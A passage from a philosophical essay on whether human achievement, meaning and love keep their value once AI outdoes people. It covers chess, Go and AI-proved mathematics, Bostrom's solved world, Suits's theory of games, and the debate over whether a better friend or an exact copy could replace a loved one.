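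Scripter accepts that people could live meaningfully in a society that had never been organised around work, but worries about the transition, when many people have lost their jobs and many others haven't. A job still marks someone as a respectable member of society then, so people without one may come to see themselves as failures, however rewarding their hobbies are. People also build up what matters to them over many years. Scripter draws on Bernard Williams's idea of a ground project, an undertaking so central to someone's life that it gives them a reason to go on living. An editor or designer in her fifties whose career collapses can't simply decide to care as much about something else, even if it is just as worthwhile. This is a good objection to telling redundant workers to take up the piano. But it concerns people who have already built their lives around work, and gives no reason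 to think that later generations would be missing anything.

### Losing to a machine at Go and chess

Sedol retired in 2019. He said that even if he became the best player in the world, there would still be "an entity that cannot be defeated." In *Human Achievement and Artificial Intelligence*, Karlan tries to work out what Sedol had lost.

If machines play Go better than any human, no human can be the greatest player of all time, counting machines as players, but Karlan thinks that distinction is worth rather little. If there were only five Go players in the universe and all of them were bad, one might be the greatest ever, but that would hardly matter. Karlan places almost all the value in how well people play. Nobody thinks less of the fastest sprinter because a fighter jet is faster. Karlan argues that thinking is no different, even though people had long regarded it as their own speciality,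 because the capacities perfectionists care about need only be central to human beings, not unique to them. If aliens turned out to have wills just like ours, exercising the human will would be no less worthwhile.

Another possible loss is difficulty, since AI tutors may make it easy to play at today's championship level. As with pills that reduce effort, the loss depends largely on whether harder tasks remain. Karlan expects the best players to find harder tasks as long as their play is well short of the limits of human ability, just as gymnasts now perform vaults far harder than those of the 1940s.

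Karlan is more worried that people will stop taking part at all. Predicting the shape of a protein from its chemical sequence used to require a lot of skill and ingenuity, and universities paid people to do it because biologists needed the answers. DeepMind's AlphaFold now supplies many of those answers. A biologist could still learn the old skill for its own sake, but a university would have little reason to pay for it. Karlan thinks the remaining opportunities may then go mainly to people who are already well off.

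Chess has had longer than Go to adjust, since the computer Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in the 1990s. Karlan reports that by 2020 chess had never been more popular, judging by registrations on the largest chess website. Grandmasters still competed for large prizes, players had learned new openings from the machines, and faster forms of the game had caught on. Registrations are an imperfect measure, because opening an account takes less commitment than joining a club and many people were stuck at home in 2020, but there is no sign that players left in large numbers. The best-known evidence that Go has fared worse is the retirement of one champion, Sedol, and Karlan mentions that Sedol may also have had political reasons for leaving the professional game in Korea.

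What happened in chess won't necessarily happen everywhere. Winning a game was seldom useful to anyone else, so there were few contributions for machines to take over. The players kept their achievements, which were the main thing they had. Mathematicians have more to lose, because they value a proof as a feat of ingenuity and also want to be the ones who settle the question.

### Mathematics after the Riemann hypothesis

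On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that many people considered the most important open problem in mathematics. He worked with Anthropic's AI system, Claude, and released the proof as about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a system for checking proofs by computer (Yates, 2026, *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*). In September OpenAI had announced an AI solution to another famous problem, about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, and in October it released hundreds more results. Yates, a mathematician, expects people to look back on the Riemann proof as the moment they realised that AI had overtaken humans at mathematics.

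According to McBurnett's *After the heroes* (2026), the Lean community certified the proof within a day, but no human had read it through. McBurnett quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard as saying "we don't even know why the theorem is true." In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, De Toffoli and Duede report that many mathematicians are deeply unhappy with the recent AI results. They argue that people should be able to share, follow and gain insight from a proof. The hypothesis is true whether or not anyone understands the code, so their argument is better read as a claim about what mathematicians want from proofs than as a doubt about the result.

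Before the November announcement, Klainerman (2026) wrote in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* that many young researchers were already wondering whether a career in mathematics still made sense. Klainerman thinks they misunderstand what mathematics is for. In the nineteenth century, Abel proved that no general formula using only arithmetic and roots solves polynomial equations of the fifth degree or higher. Galois then explained why by relating the question to the symmetries of an equation's solutions. Mathematicians have largely forgotten Abel's original proof, but Galois's ideas are now fundamental to the subject.

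Terence Tao had made a similar argument in the summer. Solving problems, training students and building theories used to go together, so mathematicians could treat the number of solved problems as a rough measure of everything else they cared about. Tao (2026), in *Mathematics in the age of AI*, expects this measure to fail when proofs become abundant. Somebody still has to check a proof, explain it, persuade others of its value and work it into the standard theory of the field. Tao considers this last step the most valuable, and wants mathematicians to give less credit for being first. Pavel Etingof and Slava Gerovitch, whom McBurnett quotes, compare credit for proofs to gold in a city where strangers have arrived with a philosopher's stone, and gold no longer works as money because anyone can make it. Cutts (2026), in *AI is turning math into a science*, describes mathematicians as having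 been both the telescope and the astronomer, which suggests they might give up the first role and keep the second.

These are the views of a few prominent people. *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey that collects such statements, warns that its sample does not estimate what mathematicians in general think. The consolation also depends on machines being worse at explaining than at proving. Tao describes their record on exposition as mixed, but Jacob Tsimerman, who won a Fields Medal in 2026, predicts that AI will surpass people at proposing conjectures and definitions too. Klainerman calls that prediction irresponsible. Within days of the Riemann announcement, people at Anthropic had used Claude to rewrite the proof in about 300,000 lines, and Michael Rubinstein had published a 265-page explanation that AI systems wrote under his direction. People still chose what to explain and to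 whom, but if explaining the proof is the new contribution, machines are already doing a good part of it.

In his 2025 essay *ChatGPT and the Meaning of Life*, the philosopher Lederman asks whether it would matter if machines made all the discoveries. He grew up thinking of discoveries as among the great prizes of life, and he admits to fits of dread at the prospect. But he concludes that being first has no value of its own. Alexander Fleming saved a vast number of lives by discovering penicillin. If it turned out that an alien had discovered it thousands of years earlier, nobody would think Fleming's life had gone any worse.

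The example shows less than it seems to, because the alien's discovery never reached Earth and patients still depended on Fleming's. If the alien had landed in 1920 with a shipload of penicillin, Fleming would have lost his contribution as well as his priority, and it is less obvious that he would have been no worse off. A researcher who rediscovers what a machine has already published is in the same position as Fleming would have been then.

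Lederman accepts that meeting other people's needs is good in itself, and that a world without needed work would lose something, but he denies that this loss would outweigh everything else. Much actual work is miserable, and he thinks it would be a strange kind of narcissism to regret the end of disease because it leaves nobody to rescue. He compares his feelings to those of people in an Italian valley who mourn their dying dialects, though few of them would go back to the poverty in which those dialects flourished. He also thinks some understanding is worth having even if a machine reached it first. A student who comes to see why the Riemann hypothesis is true will have gained something that no machine could have gained for her, even though she will not have added to what anyone else knows.

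### The solved world

Bostrom (2024), in *Deep Utopia*, considers the extreme case, in which people develop superintelligent AI safely and use it well, so that no practical purpose requires human effort and people can reshape human nature as they like. Hammerton (2024), in a review also titled *Deep Utopia*, explains the book's distinction between shallow and deep redundancy. Shallow redundancy is the end of paid work. Bostrom thinks a culture that educated people for leisure could cope with that through hobbies, conversation, nature and the arts. Deep redundancy means that effort is unnecessary even for improving oneself. People no longer need to exercise to get fit, because tiny robots can condition their bodies overnight, or study to learn, because an AI can edit knowledge and skills directly into their brains.

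Bradford suggests that the effortless violinist's real achievement may have been becoming so good, but deep redundancy would undermine this, because in a solved world anyone could become that good overnight. People could still practise for ten years if they preferred, as climbers still climb, but they would no longer have to. Bostrom even suggests that loving parents might leave much of their children's upbringing to machines that never lose patience. Lederman, who discusses this passage, is less sure, because changing a nappy meets only a small need, and the value of doing it for one's own child might outweigh doing it slightly worse than a machine would.

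Bostrom is optimistic about such lives for two main reasons. First, they could be extraordinarily rich in pleasure, beauty and intellectual absorption, and AI could give people artificial purpose by setting them challenges. Second, they could be meaningful. Bostrom grants that they would fall short on Thaddeus Metz's theory, which requires a person to be oriented towards the good in a way that produces value. But people could still love and appreciate the good things around them, and would have more opportunity to do so than anyone has now. That can be enough for meaning on Bostrom's own theory, which he calls "meaning as encompassing transcendental purpose." One difficulty is that people usually show they love something good by being prepared to do something for it, and in a solved world the good things they love would never need anything from them.

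Hammerton's main criticism is that Bostrom never weighs the gain against the loss. Bostrom suggests that wonderful experiences may make up for missing purpose, but doesn't explain how to combine the two when judging a whole life. The verdict can depend on the method. Suppose a good present-day life scores 50 for experience and 50 for purpose, and a life in the solved world scores 500 and 2. If the scores simply add up, the solved world wins by 502 to 100. If a life needs both, its value might instead be the square root of the two scores multiplied together, which makes the present-day life worth 50 and the other about 32. Hammerton makes a similar complaint about meaning. Bostrom offers a plausible theory on which utopian lives have plenty of it, but he doesn't defend the theory systematically against its rivals.

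For people who still want to make a difference that nobody has staged for them, Bostrom's last suggestion is ritual. In his review of *Deep Utopia*, Scott Alexander explains that a robot cannot fast for someone on Yom Kippur. Similarly, if a grandmother wanted her descendants to remember her, only they could do it. Alexander doubts that religion would survive in a world that had solved everything, since people there might work out which religion, if any, was true. But the grandmother's wish doesn't depend on religion, and a machine couldn't fulfil it even by keeping a far more accurate record of her life than her grandchildren could.

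## Can games take the place of necessary work?

In a solved world, anyone who wanted a challenge would have to turn down an easier way to get the same result. People could still walk up a mountain that has a lift, or work on a proof without asking a machine for it. The philosopher Bernard Suits thought they would then be playing games. In *The Grasshopper* (1978), he argued that games are what would remain once machines had met every need, and that a life of playing them is the ideal of human existence.

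### What makes something a game

Ludwig Wittgenstein used games as his main example of things that share no single defining feature, only overlapping resemblances. Suits disagreed and gave a four-part definition. A player tries to bring about some state of affairs, uses only means the rules permit, follows rules that forbid more efficient means, and accepts those rules because they make the activity possible. In his half of the paper he wrote with Tasioulas, Hurka applies this definition to golf and climbing, and to a farmer whose work resembles a game but isn't one.

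| | Golf | Climbing Everest | Harvesting by hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | The ball is in the hole | The climber is on the summit | The crop is in the barn |
| Means used | Clubs, with the ball played where it lies | Climbing | Hand tools |
| More efficient means not used | Carrying the ball to the hole | A helicopter | A mechanical harvester |
| Why not | It wouldn't be golf | It wouldn't be climbing | The farmer can't afford one |

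The goal of a game always makes sense apart from the game. In golf, the goal is to get a ball into a hole, which anyone can do without playing golf, rather than to break par, which is possible only within the game. The rules forbid the easiest route to the goal, and players then try to be as efficient as the rules allow, for instance by taking as few strokes as possible. Edmund Hillary chose the best means he could find of climbing Everest, but Suits thought he would have refused a lift to the top, according to *Homo Ludens*, Kontos's (1981) review of Suits's book. A farmer would gladly accept a harvester, but if he bought one and left it in the barn because he enjoyed using a scythe, he would be playing a game.

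Suits sums up game playing as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles." Outside games, he writes, people regard adding such obstacles as "decidedly irrational" (quoted in The Marginalian, 2026). The definition still covers a professional golfer who cares only about prize money, because he follows the rules in order to play golf, even though he plays golf to get rich. But nobody in Suits's utopia would need the money. As Hurka points out, its players would all be amateurs, who accept the rules partly because they make the game hard.

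### The Grasshopper's utopia

In Aesop's fable, the grasshopper sings all summer and has no food in winter, and the hardworking ants refuse to share theirs. Suits's Grasshopper replies that technology may one day abolish winter. He imagines a society that has solved its personal and political problems and has machines that respond to people's thoughts and supply whatever they want. At first this seems to leave people with very little. Skepticus, one of the Grasshopper's disciples, observes that they would have no labour, government, art, morality, science, love or friendship.

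Many of these activities can return, however, if people do them for their own sake. Kontos describes two of Suits's cases. One man spends his first decade in utopia travelling and lying in the sun, gets bored, and takes up carpentry, although machines already provide everyone with a house. Another takes up science, although he could look up the answer to any question he works on. The carpenter cares more about doing the building than about having the house, just as a golfer cares about more than getting the ball into the hole. The scientist is like someone who does today's crossword knowing the newspaper will print the answers tomorrow. The Grasshopper concludes that both are playing games, since each has chosen to face obstacles he could have avoided. Once people are striving again, they can win, lose and admire one another, so the Grasshopper thinks love, friendship and art can return too.

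The Grasshopper even recommends that Alexander the Great give back everything he conquered and start again, as chess players do when they set up the board for another game. Dietz finds this remedy futile. The Grasshopper thinks Alexander's failure to try it shows that he valued having conquered but never much valued conquering itself. Dietz and the Grasshopper can both be right, because the remedy helps only people who want the process.

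In *Bernard Suits' Utopia of Gameplay*, Yorke (2019) describes carpentry and science as games by default in Suits' utopia, because they become games only when nobody needs the results. Suits also wanted games by design, which would be so absorbing that people would put as much energy into them as they now put into earning a living. He urged readers to begin inventing these games immediately but didn't say what they would be like, and Yorke thinks we cannot know. Yorke argues that if the games must be neither immoral nor boring, they can't include boxing, which injures people, or Diplomacy, which requires lying, or even chess, which people with endless time might exhaust.

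John Danaher considers these standards too strict. On his blog, Philosophical Disquisitions (2018), he replies that better medicine could repair a boxer's injuries, and that misleading an opponent in Diplomacy is hardly lying when everyone expects it. A game that people will eventually solve can still entertain them until they do, and someone can then invent another. He also expects many of the games to be familiar activities done for fun. These replies are convincing and make Suits's utopia easier to imagine than Yorke allows, but they don't settle whether people would want to live there.

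Skepticus objects that not everyone is keen on games and that people want their activities to have a purpose. This prompts the Grasshopper to have a vision of utopia's downfall, in which its citizens decide that lives made up only of games are scarcely worth living and come to treat building houses and doing science as necessary for human survival. The vision also explains the Grasshopper's recurring dream, in which he persuades people one by one that they have been playing games all along, and each vanishes as soon as he succeeds.

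A profile of the philosopher Deborah Vossen in Research Outreach (2020) describes this as a choice between delusion and oblivion. To avoid both, Vossen proposes building utopia around games that bring everyone into the state of absorption athletes call being in the zone. But machines that grant every wish could presumably produce that state directly, so it can't be the whole reason to play.

How many people would feel as the Grasshopper fears? Yorke compares the arrival of utopia to retirement, which is welcome to people with projects of their own and miserable for some who lived for their jobs. Suits himself expected newcomers to need "occupational methadone," make-believe versions of their old work. Yorke suggests that the despair belongs to this early period and that later utopians could be happy. The fear would then be more about the transition to utopia than about life there, like Scripter's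 worry about people who lose their careers. But Skepticus may also mean that the unhappy citizens are right. Nobody would need their houses, and reassurance from a later generation that had never wanted to be useful wouldn't change that. An answer to them would have to show that an activity can be worthwhile when its result isn't.

### Why a trivial goal can be worth pursuing

Hurka finds two sources of value in games. One is difficulty, and rules that merely make a game harder than it might have been don't guarantee it. The rules of rock, paper, scissors forbid the easiest way to win, waiting to see what the other player throws, but the game is still too easy to be worth much. The other is the player's attitude. Hurka thinks that if something is good, loving it for what makes it good is a further good, so someone who plays for the challenge does something good for the right reason. Pete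 Rose, a baseball player with a reputation for doing almost anything to win, told an opposing coach during a 1975 World Series game that, win or lose, they were in the greatest game ever played. He said much the same after his team lost.

Aristotle would have objected that when an activity aims at a product, the product is what matters. A ball in a hole is worth nothing, so golf is worth nothing either. He ranked such activities below those, like contemplation, that contain their own end. Hurka replies that an activity can need an external goal and still get its value from the way a person pursues it. A golfer has to aim at the hole, but the value lies in the planning, precision and skill that the rules make necessary. This value is easy to overlook in useful work such as harvesting, because the harvest feeds a family. Hurka finds the same idea in Marx, who expected people to go on producing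 things after the end of scarcity because they would want to.

Hurka allows that people who are troubled by valuing difficulty alone, since genocide is difficult too, can restrict the claim to activities with good or neutral aims, which still covers golf. Reaching the goal also matters. If two players go through the same complicated process and one fails through bad luck, Hurka thinks the successful player's activity was worth more.

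Hurka still ranks games below equally difficult activities with valuable goals. Leading a nation out of oppression might be as complex as winning a major chess tournament. The political campaign does more good, and Hurka argues that it is also better as an activity. He uses Derek Parfit's example of someone who spends a lifetime working to preserve Venice. If Venice survives because of that work, the person's life and efforts were better in themselves than if the city had been destroyed. Hurka therefore thinks people should admire Nelson Mandela more than Garry Kasparov. Utopians could go through the steps of practising medicine, but if pressing a button would cure the patient, their efforts would lack the extra value of having cured someone.

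Hurka nevertheless thinks that such a utopia could be better overall than any world in which people need one another's work. Suppose a difficult project is worth 17 as a process and another 10 if it achieves something valuable. A successful rescue is then worth 27, and an equally difficult game is worth 17. Someone with the time and energy to play two such games instead of carrying out one rescue gets 34. A rescue also requires somebody to be in danger, which isn't included in the rescuer's score. G. E. Moore similarly thought that compassion for real suffering was a great good, but that the best possible world could not contain it.

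Avery Kolers gives games a larger role, arguing in *The Grasshopper's Error* (2015) that the best life is one played as an open-ended role-playing game. This may weaken Skepticus's complaint that life would be merely a game, because there would be no serious life outside the game to compare it with. But it would not restore the value that Hurka finds missing, since the patients would still not need the doctor.

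### Enough good games

Most jobs are nothing like leading a nation to freedom. Danaher (2019), in *Automation and Utopia*, regards work as a source of misery for most people and welcomes its end. With their needs met, people could invent and play games and explore virtual worlds more absorbing than any that now exist, and Danaher thinks this could be an ideal form of human flourishing. It is fair to compare games with ordinary jobs, and the comparison favours games over much of the work people do. It favours them less for nurses or teachers who like their jobs, because they would be giving up work that is both absorbing and useful.

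A utopia of games also needs enough different games. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher, discussed this in a series of essays from 2008 and 2009 on what would make a very good future enjoyable. In *High Challenge*, he compares life to a computer game, which doesn't always improve as it gets easier. He argues that the aim should be to remove tedious work and make room for better challenges, because people care how they reach a goal as well as whether they reach it.

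Another essay, *Complex Novelty*, uses an example from Greg Egan's novel *Permutation City*. A man who runs as software has arranged to be fascinated by carving table legs, and has made more than 160,000 of them. Yudkowsky finds the prospect repellent, even though the man isn't bored, because he has stopped learning. Learning gradually uses up challenges, since nobody can have the same insight twice. Someone who understands why a careful player never loses at tic-tac-toe gains little from a version with different symbols. Quick learners exhaust games faster, but Yudkowsky thinks greater intelligence also opens up enough new problems that minds that keep growing need not run out.

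Yudkowsky's point about the table legs qualifies Danaher's suggestion that people could always move on to another game, since a series of 10,000 puzzles might contain only a dozen ideas. But the point assumes that learning is good in itself. A hedonist could accept the carver's life, and would probably think the carving unnecessary if the carver could have the same pleasure without it.

### Artificial purpose

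Bostrom uses the term "artificial purpose" for a goal that someone adopts or is given in order to have something to strive for. It matters a good deal where the goal comes from.

People can set goals for themselves, such as running a marathon in under four hours, even if nobody else cares. Such a goal is weak because the runner can change it to four and a half hours at the thirtieth kilometre. If people could edit their own minds, the runner might ask for a stronger desire to finish, but could presumably also ask to have it removed.

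A designer can also assign goals. An AI might send someone on a quest to find a lost manuscript by following clues, and refuse to change the rules on request. This makes the goal firmer, but the person still needs a reason to pursue it. If the AI hid the manuscript only to give the person something to find, finding it does the AI no good and adds nothing to anyone's knowledge. The searcher then has the same reasons to play as a golfer does, and may be worse off if the AI has concealed that the quest is a game.

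Other people's wishes can provide much less artificial goals. A grandmother may want her descendants to remember her, and a friend may want a particular person to cook her birthday dinner at home, even if a machine would cook it much better. Only the people they have in mind can fulfil these wishes. The cook can't cancel the goal by losing interest, because the friend would still want the dinner. On a desire theory of well-being, cooking it may be a contribution in Dietz's sense, since it gives the friend something she wants and would not otherwise get. A hedonist would say that only her pleasure matters, and a machine could supply that.

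A designer might try to manufacture these wishes too, by creating a grandmother who longs to be remembered so that her grandchildren have something to do. This resembles Athena's favour to Sisyphus, because the grandchildren's efforts make a difference only because someone created the need for them. Ordinary games produce similar goals without anyone having to manufacture a wish. A football team that wants to play with human teammates needs its goalkeeper to turn up on Saturday, even though football itself is unnecessary.

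### Stakes, exits and tuned difficulty

An obvious complaint is that the stakes are fake. Machines can catch a climber in a solved world if she falls, and nobody else is better off if she reaches the summit. In *Emotional Involvement*, another essay in the series, Yudkowsky objects to a future of endless computer games because the episodes would be disconnected and have no lasting consequences.

But games can have lasting consequences. A footballer who misses the deciding penalty in a final has really lost the final, and may think about it for years. Danaher, on Philosophical Disquisitions, expects that people with plenty of food and shelter would start to treat social status as a need and pursue it as urgently as they once pursued those. The stakes would be real enough, but someone who plays mainly for status is more like the professional golfer than the amateur, so raising the stakes may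 make people play less for the sake of the game. The complaint is right that games have no patient who will die unless the doctor does well. Hurka concedes this loss, but it would be strange to make patients ill to avoid it.

Being able to quit, or to ask a machine for the result, need not stop people from taking a challenge seriously. Climbers can already turn back or use a helicopter. For Suits, a game has to be voluntary, so being able to quit is part of what makes it a game. Yorke worries about the opposite problem, that people born into a world with only games would never have chosen to play. He thinks Suits can answer this because the citizens of Suits's utopia can stop using the machines and go back to necessary work.

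Yudkowsky suggests in *Harmful Options* that a computer game with an easier route always in view would probably be less fun, even for players who never took it. Players can remedy this by making the easy route harder to reach without removing it, for instance by agreeing at the start of a season that the machines will not help until the season ends. They would still have chosen the restriction, just as golfers choose not to carry the ball.

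Looking up the answer to a question permanently removes the challenge of finding it. A climber who takes the helicopter today can walk up the mountain next week, but a scientist who looks up an explanation can't go back to not knowing it without editing his memory. Suits held that players of a game must not know the outcome beforehand. If he was right, people who knew everything couldn't play games at all, although telepaths could still play poker if they agreed not to read one another's minds.

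The most troubling objection, that a designer who tunes the difficulty has already decided the result, rests on the same requirement. Suppose a chess program always pairs a player with someone of equal strength. If there are no draws, she will win about 500 of her next 1,000 games, however much she improves. The program more or less settles how often she wins, but how she plays still determines which games she wins and whether she spends next year beating beginners or grandmasters. If the program instead weakens her opponent whenever she falls behind, she will win even when she plays badly, and the victories are no longer her doing.

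A designer therefore has to leave players able to fail. Yudkowsky's *Free to Optimize* points towards one way to do this, in which a powerful AI improves the general rules of the world and lets people work out their own lives within them. A harder case is a designer that predicts people so well that it offers each climber only mountains she will manage to climb. She still has to climb them, just as a child still has to solve a puzzle that a parent knows he can solve. She seems to deserve credit for each summit but not for her perfect record, because the designer would have chosen easier mountains for a weaker climber.

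### Would Bradford call it an achievement?

For Bradford, an achievement must be difficult, meaning that it takes intense effort, and the person must bring it about competently. Unnecessary obstacles can demand as much effort and competence as necessary ones, so a game can meet both conditions as long as it is hard enough and nobody has rigged it. Rock, paper, scissors fails because it takes too little effort, and a lottery fails because skill doesn't affect who wins.

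Suits's definition also helps with a difficulty in Bradford's account. Injecting capsaicin seemed a poor way to improve an essay because the pain interfered with the writing without being part of it. The rules of a game make certain obstacles part of the task, so a bunker is part of golf in a way that a stone in the player's shoe isn't. But the definition also allows someone to invent a game called writing in pain, with capsaicin in the rules. For Bradford, the essay would then be an achievement with at least as much claim to value as before. Hurka has better grounds for calling it a bad game, because the pain adds effort without adding variety or precision to what the writer has to do.

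Under deep redundancy, in which people no longer need effort even to improve themselves, they could still prepare for these games, but the preparation would change. If a machine can install a virtuoso's skill overnight, a violinist who practises for ten years has turned down a much more efficient means to the same end. If she turned it down for the sake of the practice, she is playing a game by Suits's definition, and the practice can be an achievement by Bradford's. If she gives up after nine years and has the skill installed, she will play just as well, but her skill will have come from the machine, like everyone else's.

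## Why will a better friend, or an exact copy, not do instead?

Someone who wants a particular friend to cook her birthday dinner will not be satisfied with a better cook. She would probably turn down an exact double of her friend too, if she knew about the switch. Love and friendship attach to a particular person and not to whoever has the same qualities. This particularity is easy to recognise but hard to justify, and it is one of the main reasons for doubting that anyone could mass produce friendship, since mass production works best when one item will do as well as another.

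### Loving someone for their qualities

Suppose Anna loves Ben because he is funny, kind and calm in a crisis. These seem to be equally good reasons to love anyone else with the same qualities, and better reasons to love someone funnier, kinder and calmer. If Anna meets such a person, she should apparently leave Ben for them. If someone makes an exact copy of Ben, she should not mind which of the two she is with. But if she loves Ben for no quality at all, it is hard to see why she loves him and not the man next door. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Love* (2005) describes the worry in terms of fungibility. Money is fungible because two $5 bills do just as well as a $10 bill. The puzzle is how Anna can have reasons for loving Ben that do not make him fungible too.

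Some philosophers have accepted that people love only qualities. Grau's *Irreplaceability and Unique Value* traces this idea to Plato's *Symposium*, in which Socrates reports the priestess Diotima's view that people love only what is good. She says a lover should begin with one beautiful body, realise that other bodies are just as beautiful, and move on to souls, then the sciences, and finally the idea of the good itself. Pascal reached a similar conclusion by imagining a woman whose lover loses interest after smallpox destroys her beauty. He could also lose interest if she lost her judgement or her memory, though she would still be herself. Since nobody could love a soul without qualities, Pascal decided that we never love anyone, only qualities.

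Grau thinks this argument overlooks a possibility. A table is brown and wooden, but it is neither a collection of properties nor a mysterious something hidden behind them. Likewise, Ben is a man with various qualities, and Anna can love the man. In *Love and History*, Grau (2010) puts this as a distinction between the ground of love and its object. Ben's humour may have drawn Anna to him, but it doesn't follow that his humour is what she loves.

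This is a good answer to Pascal, but it doesn't settle what Anna should do when somebody funnier comes along. According to Wong's *A Temporal Relationship Theory for the Justification of Love*, a theory of love has to explain both that people fall in love for reasons and that their love can outlast those reasons.

If Anna's history with Ben counts in his favour, he becomes harder to replace, but not irreplaceable. Suppose his qualities are worth 70 to her and a stranger's are worth 80, but her years with Ben add 15. Ben is then worth more to her than the stranger, by 85 to 80. But she should still leave him as soon as she meets someone worth 90, and a copy of Ben who seemed to remember all those years would also be worth 85.

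Grau uses a thought experiment to test the harder case, an exact copy. A close friend is about to move to a planet exactly like Earth, where she will pursue the same plans with the same success. You will never hear from her again. An exact replica, made just before she leaves, will take over her life here, and you will not be able to tell the difference. Grau expects most people to find this disturbing. Those who don't can imagine being sent away and replaced themselves, and learning that their friend doesn't mind. They could then reasonably wonder whether she had ever cared about them.

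### A couple, a person and a past

Robert Nozick wrote in 1974 that love is not transferable, even to someone who "scores" higher on the qualities that first inspired it. His later explanation, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, was that lovers want to form a "we", a shared identity in which they pool their well-being and some of their decisions. For example, one of them might find an interesting article and leave it for the other, who would enjoy it more, because only one of them needs to read it. On this view, someone who left their partner for a better one would destroy the "we", and with it part of their own extended self.

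This explains why Anna would lose more than Ben's jokes if she left him. She might still be right to leave, just as people sometimes have good reason to give up a career or a country that has become part of who they are. Neera Badhwar has the opposite worry, that Nozick's lovers could never leave, whatever their partners turned into, which would be more like addiction than love.

An exact copy is a harder case for Nozick's theory, because it would leave the same articles for Anna and make the same share of the decisions. If the "we" is a pattern of sharing, it seems to survive the swap, much as an orchestra survives a change of violinist. If the "we" consists of these two particular people, the swap ends it, but then the theory assumes that the particular person matters instead of explaining why. Nozick also suggested that nobody else could have precisely the beloved's traits, but an exact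 copy would have them. And the theory fits couples better than friends, who seldom pool their decisions to that extent.

In *Love as a Moral Emotion*, Velleman rejects the idea that people have to be unlike anyone else to be irreplaceable. He thinks adults confuse children by telling them they are special because nobody is quite like them. Basing a child's specialness on uniqueness is like writing a job description so narrow that only one applicant fits it. If a second applicant also fitted, the first would lose any special claim.

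Velleman's alternative comes from Kant, who distinguished price from dignity. Something with a price has an equivalent that can take its place. Price suits things we could bring about, because we cannot bring about everything we want and need a way to compare our options. But a person already exists, so the right response is to appreciate that person rather than produce more of the same or look for a better one. For Kant, every person has dignity because every person has a rational nature, which Velleman interprets as a capacity to care about things reflectively. Velleman describes love as an awareness of this value that disarms our emotional defences and lets us really look at someone. Anna can therefore value Ben for something he shares with everyone else and still refuse to compare him with anyone.

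On this view, neither a better candidate nor a copy gives Anna any reason to replace Ben, because he has a kind of value that does not permit replacement. This seems to be the best explanation of why an offer to swap a friend is insulting. The view is less helpful in explaining why Anna loves Ben in particular. Velleman thinks there may be causes of this but no justification. So if Ben and his copy both turn up at her door and she can let in only one, their dignity gives her no reason to choose Ben. Lord (2026) defends a different Kantian theory, partly because he thinks the existing ones cannot make sense of ordinary partiality.

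Niko Kolodny argues that the relationship itself justifies love. A father's reason for loving his daughter is that she is his daughter, and a friend's reason is the friendship the two have built. Anna therefore has a reason to love Ben that does not apply to a more amusing stranger or to Ben's copy. Neither has such a relationship with her, although the copy thinks he does.

Someone who has made a promise has a reason to keep it, and doesn't normally have a reason to look for better promises she could have made. Anna's friendship with Ben might similarly give her reasons within the friendship without being compared with other possible friendships, so it need not work like the bonus of 15 points. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises a reasonable doubt about accounts of this kind: the mere fact that I have loved someone in the past doesn't seem to justify continuing. A long and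 miserable relationship also has plenty of history, so Kolodny needs to say which relationships provide reasons, without requiring them to be the best available. His account also explains less about the beginning of love, when there is hardly any relationship to value.

Harry Frankfurt is more willing to do without a justification for love. He regards love as a matter of the will, a settled concern that shapes what someone does. He thinks people often value what they love because they love it, rather than the other way round. Parents, for example, do not usually assess a baby before becoming devoted to it. A higher-scoring rival therefore gives Anna no reason to leave Ben, because she never loved him for his score. Frankfurt also imagined meeting an exact duplicate of his daughter. Grau reports that Frankfurt wasn't sure how he would react, but was sure he wouldn't conclude that he had been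 wrong to love his daughter as he did.

Frankfurt's account describes devotion well, but it makes particularity depend entirely on the lover. If a drug transferred Anna's devotion to the copy overnight, the copy would have the same value for her that Ben once had. She could object to taking the drug beforehand because she cared about Ben, but afterwards she would have nothing to regret, and it is difficult to say on this account what mistake she would be making.

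Grau compares love with naming, an analogy he takes from the philosopher Robert Kraut. The word "stapler" applies to anything that fits the description of a stapler, but the name "Lisa" refers to a woman with a particular origin and history, and doesn't switch to someone else who is exactly similar. Love for Lisa is likewise directed at her for as long as it lasts. It need not last forever or survive every change in her, and Kraut allows that every love has its limits.

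Grau doesn't think Anna can fully justify this attachment, because any reason she gives will be general enough to apply to somebody else. He regards the attachment as one of the basic concerns from which other reasons come, and as neither rational nor irrational itself. He compares it to people's concern for themselves. Most people want to go on living, and would not be satisfied to hear that someone just like them will live instead, but few could say why without repeating themselves. Mark Johnston, whom Grau quotes, adds that people who demand a justification usually want to know how the concern makes the world go better, although they cannot justify their concern for the world in any deeper way.

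| Account | Why not trade up? | Why not accept the copy? |
|---|---|---|
| Nozick | It would destroy a shared identity | Unclear, since the copy could take over the same role |
| Velleman | A person's value rules out comparison | The same, though it doesn't favour the original over the copy |
| Kolodny | The rival has no relationship with the lover | The copy has none either |
| Frankfurt | Love did not depend on the beloved's merits | The lover's concern is for the original, as long as it lasts |
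| Grau | Love is for an individual | The copy is a different individual |

These answers can be combined, since Velleman explains what is wrong with treating Ben as replaceable and Kolodny explains why Anna has a closer connection to Ben than to his copy. Grau is probably right that justification runs out at some point, but that point seems to come later than he suggests, which is clearer when the copy has a name.

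### Mary Smith and her Replica

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit imagines falling in love with a woman called Mary Smith, who then uses a machine that makes a Replica of her. Parfit says that he would love the Replica and ought to. He means that the best kind of love would extend to her and that he could have only bad reasons for refusing it, not that refusing would be immoral.

Parfit's view of love follows from his view of survival. He argues that what matters in survival is the continuity of a person's memories, intentions and character, whatever its cause, rather than numerical identity. Mary's Replica has this continuity with Mary. If identity doesn't matter to Mary when she thinks about her own future, it is hard to see why it should matter to the person who loves her.

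Parfit accepts that Mary's identical twin could not simply take her place after months or years together, because the twin was not part of that shared history. But the Replica has what he calls quasi-memories of the relationship, which are like memories except that the person who has them need not have had the original experience. The Replica can therefore laugh at the same old jokes and knows which subjects to avoid.

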